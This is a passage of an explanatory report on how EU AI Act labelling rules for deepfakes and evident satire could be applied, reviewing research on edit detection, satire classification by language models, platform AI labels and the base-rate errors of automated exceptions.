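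This weakness matters for the law because a dishonest edit to a news photograph is meant to look normal. A detector that reacts to strangeness will catch a two-headed dog but miss the absent factory owner. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026), a collection of 231,000 pictures edited from written instructions, likewise found that existing tools for locating edits are much less accurate on such pictures.

Detecting an edit would not establish its meaning, because a tool that outlined where a man had been removed from an image could not show that he owned the factory.

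#### Edited text

Text detectors can now estimate which words AI changed. *MixDetect* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.885 for separating edited words from untouched ones. The detector also estimates how heavily AI edited the whole text. Its ranking of versions of the same text by amount of editing matched that of EditLens, an existing tool, in at least 97.9% of comparisons.

As with pictures, the amount of editing is a poor guide to its effect. The false headline about the library closure differed from the true one by only a few words. A useful test would compare the claims in the two versions, so it would need the human-written one.

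### Does it meet the legal definition of a deepfake?

Even experts apply the EU definition inconsistently. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, turned the European Commission's July guidelines into a set of written rules and applied them to 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Three of the researchers did the coding, after refining the rules several times on other posts. For 453 posts, two people coded each one separately before discussing their differences:

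| Question | How often the two coders agreed | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it show a person, object, place, entity or event? | 91.0% | 0.49 |
| Does the subject exist, or could it plausibly exist? | 81.3% | 0.58 |
| Does it resemble the real thing? | 78.4% | 0.55 |
| Would it falsely appear authentic or truthful? | 89.1% | 0.67 |
| Overall, is it a deepfake? | 84.3% | 0.68 |

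Kappa is 0 if coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The scores here show moderate to substantial agreement. A model that copied one coder perfectly would still disagree with the other on about one post in six, so anyone claiming that a model is "95% accurate" at applying this definition would need to explain whose answers it matched.

Rijsbosch and colleagues judged posts from the viewpoint of someone with little digital experience, which is close to the Commission's approach. They suggest testing how well AI models apply their rules but do not report results of such a test. They did not code whether posts were evidently satire, so their data cannot be used to test whether a model can choose between the ordinary and the lighter label.

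#### Models and the AI Act

Researchers have tested models on other parts of the AI Act. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) describes a system that looks up passages of the Act and sorts invented scenarios by risk level. The system was much worse at separating "limited" from "minimal" risk than at identifying prohibited and high-risk uses, which the Act spells out. Its choice between "limited" and "minimal" could change with the keywords in the scenario.

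Systems with transparency duties are usually called "limited risk", so this weakness is closely related to the labelling rules. But in that test, models classify AI systems, whereas Article 50 also requires a decision about each deepfake or published text. A model could correctly classify a video generator as subject to Article 50 and still misjudge whether a particular sketch was evidently satirical.

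### Is it evidently satire?

Language models have become good at explaining written satire. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) gave models articles from the Australian satirical site The Betoota Advocate and asked what real event or attitude each one targeted and how the joke worked. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.48 for naming the target and 4.98 for the explanation, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.08 and 4.91.

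Four small open models scored only 1.68 to 2.03 for the target. They often repeated the article's invented people and events as if they were real. A platform that used a small model to save money could therefore make mistakes that a larger model would avoid.

The test's design limits what we can conclude from it about labels. Every article was satire, so the models did not have to distinguish satire from news. The larger models were tested on only 100 articles each. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers. When three of the researchers scored a sample of a small model's answers, they agreed well about the target but poorly about the quality of the explanation.

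#### Satire or deception?

Separating satire from false news is closer to the legal task. *WISE* (2025) reports that a small text model sorted 20,000 posts into satire and fake news with 87.6% accuracy. The posts came from Fakeddit, which categorizes each post by the Reddit forum where it appeared, so the model may have learned the style of particular forums. That would not help with a post from elsewhere.

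The most relevant test of images, *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025), used models that are now old. The study collected 9,576 X and Reddit posts with AI-generated images and sorted them into humour or satire, art, and misinformation. Its best classifier scored 96.6% on images like those in its training data, but 71.6% on the real posts.

The classifier did far worse on satire from X, recognising only 13.6% of the humorous posts, compared with 69.6% of those from Reddit. The researchers attribute this to the small number of such posts in the training data. The source of the posts may also matter. The Reddit posts came from forums for AI jokes and memes, while the posts from X had attracted Community Notes, so at least one reader had thought they needed an explanation. Whether jokes like these need a label depends on how the word "evidently" is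 interpreted.

The dataset cannot show whether a model applies that word correctly, however. Community Note writers can mark a post as clear satire or as satire that misleads, but Skoularikis and colleagues put both into one category. Under EU law, clear satire may carry the lighter label, while misleading satire needs the ordinary one. A classifier could therefore identify all the satire in the dataset and still choose the wrong label for the misleading satire.

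Other research uses categories that fit the law no better. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) used a model to sort images by apparent intent. Satirical political content counted as "benign" and mocking a person counted as "defamatory", so a clip that makes fun of a finance minister fits both categories.

Satirical video has had less attention than text or images. The closest collection, *Harm or Humor* (2026), includes 1,202 humorous clips, but it addresses whether humour is harmful. That is a separate question from whether it fools people, since even a harmless joke can do so.

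#### Languages and cultures

Satire depends on local knowledge, which may affect how well models interpret it. Gupta and colleagues asked the four small models to identify the kind of narrator each article used, for example a naive one who does not notice that anything is wrong. Every model scored higher on articles from The Onion, an American site, than on those from the Australian site, by 8 to 28 percentage points. Culture may not explain the whole gap, because the study used only one site per country and the two may also differ in style or difficulty.

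The best model can also change with the language. In Chinese, the open model InternVL2.5-8B scored 64.0 out of 100 at recognising metaphors in pictures with text, against 55.5 for OpenAI's older GPT-4o, according to *CFMS* (2026). In English, GPT-4o led at recognising sarcasm. A regulator in a small country should therefore not assume that a model tested on American jokes will understand local satire.

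#### The wording of the question

Small changes to the instructions can alter the result as much as changing the model. When Skoularikis and colleagues simply asked a small general-purpose model to sort the posts, it was right 50.1% of the time. Telling it to choose misinformation over satire in doubtful cases raised accuracy to 62.3%. Asking it to describe the image first raised it to 66.7%. The instruction for doubtful cases resembles the EU's approach, under which unclear satire gets the ordinary label.

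Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 wrongly called real entertainment news fake more often than real hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Some models may therefore be more likely to misjudge content with a light tone, which could be a problem for satire. Telling the model to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news halved DeepSeek's false alarms but hardly helped GPT-5.2, so a change that helps one model may do little for another.

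### What a test of the whole decision would need

A full test would have to give models the same kind of evidence a regulator would have. Each case would include the content, the caption, the account's history, the place of publication and, for edited work, the original. Cases about text would also need the publisher's record of who approved which version.

Changing one fact at a time while keeping the pixels the same would show whether a model applies the law or reacts to appearances, because the correct answer might change. The missing man in the factory-fire photograph would be a dog-walker in one version and the owner in another. The sober video of the minister would appear once in a members-only comedy newsletter and once in an open feed.

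Several lawyers would decide each case separately, and the researchers would record where the lawyers disagreed. A model should not lose points for an uncertain answer on those cases. It should also be able to answer that it needs specific evidence, such as the original photograph, because that is better than guessing confidently.

The test would need cases from several countries and languages, including satire about local politics. Researchers would repeat each question in different words and include recent cases that the models could not have met in training. Yu and colleagues note that models may already have seen some of the circulating images they used. The test would also need a realistic mix of cases, because evident satire is probably a small share of all AI video.

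### What platforms do now

Large platforms mostly avoid judging whether an exception applies. Their automatic labels indicate that AI was used, and the labeling relies heavily on marks that AI generators leave in the file.

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested this with 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, which they had made with ten popular AI tools. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable marks. The researchers uploaded them without declaring AI use and checked for labels after 24 hours:

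| Platform | How it says it detects AI content | Uploads it labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Marks from Meta's own tools and industry-standard signals | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | Its own AI effects and C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | Its own AI tools, C2PA metadata and an internal detection system | 5 of 8 |
| X | It does not say | 7 of 17 |

The platforms missed some files whose marks were intact. They also removed most of the original marks during upload, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can read. TikTok consistently added its own marks to downloaded files, which helps the next platform recognise those files.

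Ordinary posts were labelled less often than these test files. The researchers searched for words such as "war", "police" and "politician" and identified 43 deepfakes among the results, of which only 14 had a platform label. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. Some labels were also easy to miss. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels appeared only in the post's description, as did 18% on YouTube.

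YouTube introduced its internal detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove a label that this system has applied, but not one based on more reliable signals. People who did not use AI can therefore correct a mistake, but a hoaxer could also remove an accurate label. In October, YouTube also began labelling AI-generated music (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*).

#### Meta and the retouched photographs

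Meta found in 2024 that detecting the use of AI in a picture was not enough to decide whether to label it. It had begun labeling pictures "Made with AI" when their metadata contained signs of an AI tool. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching, such as removing a speck with an AI feature in Photoshop. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on pictures it detected as fully AI-generated.

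The metadata correctly showed that the photographers had used an AI tool, but not whether the edit had changed anything important. Putting the notice in a menu avoids a prominent label when a photographer has only removed a speck, but it also makes the notice easy to miss when someone has removed a witness from the picture. In August 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues still found both kinds of notice on Instagram, some on the post itself and others only in its description.

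#### When a wrong classification costs more than a label

Platforms also remove AI content or show it to fewer people. The Digital Services Act requires them to file a short explanation of each moderation decision in a public database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined about 153 million explanations filed by April 2026 for content that platforms had tagged as synthetic media. About 130 million were for removals, 19 million for reduced visibility and 1.4 million for labels.

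The tag does not prove that a platform acted because the content was synthetic, and platforms may not report all their labels. But the figures suggest that comedians should worry about removal as well as where the icon goes, since a classifier could mistake a sketch for a harmful fake and the whole post could be taken down.

Sekwenz also cites an earlier study of TikTok's warning labels on COVID-19 videos. Of the videos that its researchers checked by hand, 37.3% were harmless but had a warning, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had none. Those labels were about health, not AI, but they show how an automatic system can warn about the wrong videos on a large scale.

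### Why most of the exceptions could be wrong

A platform might want a classifier to find evident satire and give it the lighter label. If satire is rare, many of the items that even an accurate classifier picked out would not be satire.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 realistic AI videos, of which 5,000 are evident satire, and the classifier is right 90% of the time on each group. It correctly gives the lighter label to 4,500 satirical videos, but it also gives that label to 9,500 of the other 95,000. About two-thirds of the 14,000 lighter labels are therefore wrong.

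Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic of the classifier's 90% score. The other group is 19 times as large, so a small error rate there produces more videos than a high success rate on satire. If the classifier still catches 90% of the satire, the result depends on how well it handles everything else:

| Right on videos that are not evident satire | Lighter labels given wrongly | Share of all lighter labels that are wrong |
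|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,500 | 68% |
| 95% | 4,750 | 51% |
| 99% | 950 | 17% |
| 99.5% | 475 | 10% |

None of the tests of satire described above comes near 99% on real posts.

Considering context, such as who posted a video, improves these odds more easily than building a better model. Suppose the platform uses the same classifier only on 1,000 videos from established comedy accounts, half of which are evident satire. It would give the lighter label to 450 satirical videos and 50 others, so 90% of its lighter labels would be right. But new comedians would not benefit, and someone could buy an old comedy account to post hoaxes.

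The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. In the first example, the classifier denies the lighter label to 500 satirical videos, so their makers have to accept an icon on the picture. The 9,500 videos that wrongly get the lighter label may include hoaxes, and that label disappears when someone downloads the video and sends it on. A platform that is unsure should therefore keep the ordinary label.

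### Three jobs for a model

How useful a model is depends on where it sits in the process, because each position comes with different evidence:

| Role | Evidence it has | Evidence it lacks | Job that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator | The user's request, any original file, the output | Where the user will publish it, and later edits | Marking the file and recording what changed |
| The platform's classifier | The post, caption, account and any surviving marks | The request, the original and the publisher's records | Telling viewers that AI was used |
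| The adviser | Whatever the person asking provides | Whatever that person leaves out | Finding missing facts before a person decides |

#### The generator

A company whose generator makes the minister's video knows for certain that AI was used. If someone uploads a photograph for editing, the company also has both versions and can list the differences, which the detectors above could not do reliably from the finished picture.

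An AI model cannot tell whether a request is honest. A comedian and a hoaxer can both ask for "a parody of the finance minister announcing a tax on laughter", and either can then crop the result or remove the caption. The word "parody" in a request should therefore not switch off the marks that identify the output as AI-generated. EU law requires these marks for satire anyway.

A generator could still warn the user that a video looks real and might need a label, or tell someone editing a picture that the tool removed one person and brightened the sky.

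#### The platform

A platform can see the account's name and the caption, which help a good deal in identifying satire. But it handles so many posts that rare categories produce the errors in the invented example. It also does not have the newsroom's approval records, so it cannot know whether an AI-written article qualifies for the exception for reviewed text.

An automated system is best suited to the narrow task of reading marks that identify AI content, showing a clear notice, and keeping that notice when people repost. It could also let creators describe a video as satire, and show that the description is the creator's own. The AI label would stay in place, so a hoaxer who misused the option would gain little.

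#### The adviser

An AI adviser can request evidence that a platform lacks. The picture editor can give the model the original photograph, the edited one and the article. The model can then flag that the missing man resembles the factory owner in another picture, and that the article says he was abroad. The editor can check both points and decide whether to publish.

Before posting the minister's video, the comedian can similarly use a model to generate questions, such as who can see the account, whether the joke is clear without the caption and what viewers will see if someone forwards the clip. These questions are more useful than asking the model whether the video needs a label, because the comedian already knows why the video is funny.

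People who ask a model whether a label is owed can leave out awkward facts or rephrase the question until they get the answer they want. Organisations can reduce this risk by using a fixed list of factual questions, such as "Can people outside your subscribers see this?", which is harder to slant than "Is this obviously satire?" They can also put the same case to the model in several wordings and use the ordinary label if the answers differ.

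A newsroom can have a model compare a draft with a council's minutes and list the discrepancies, but under the EU's disclosure rules for text, the model's check does not count as human review, however good it is.
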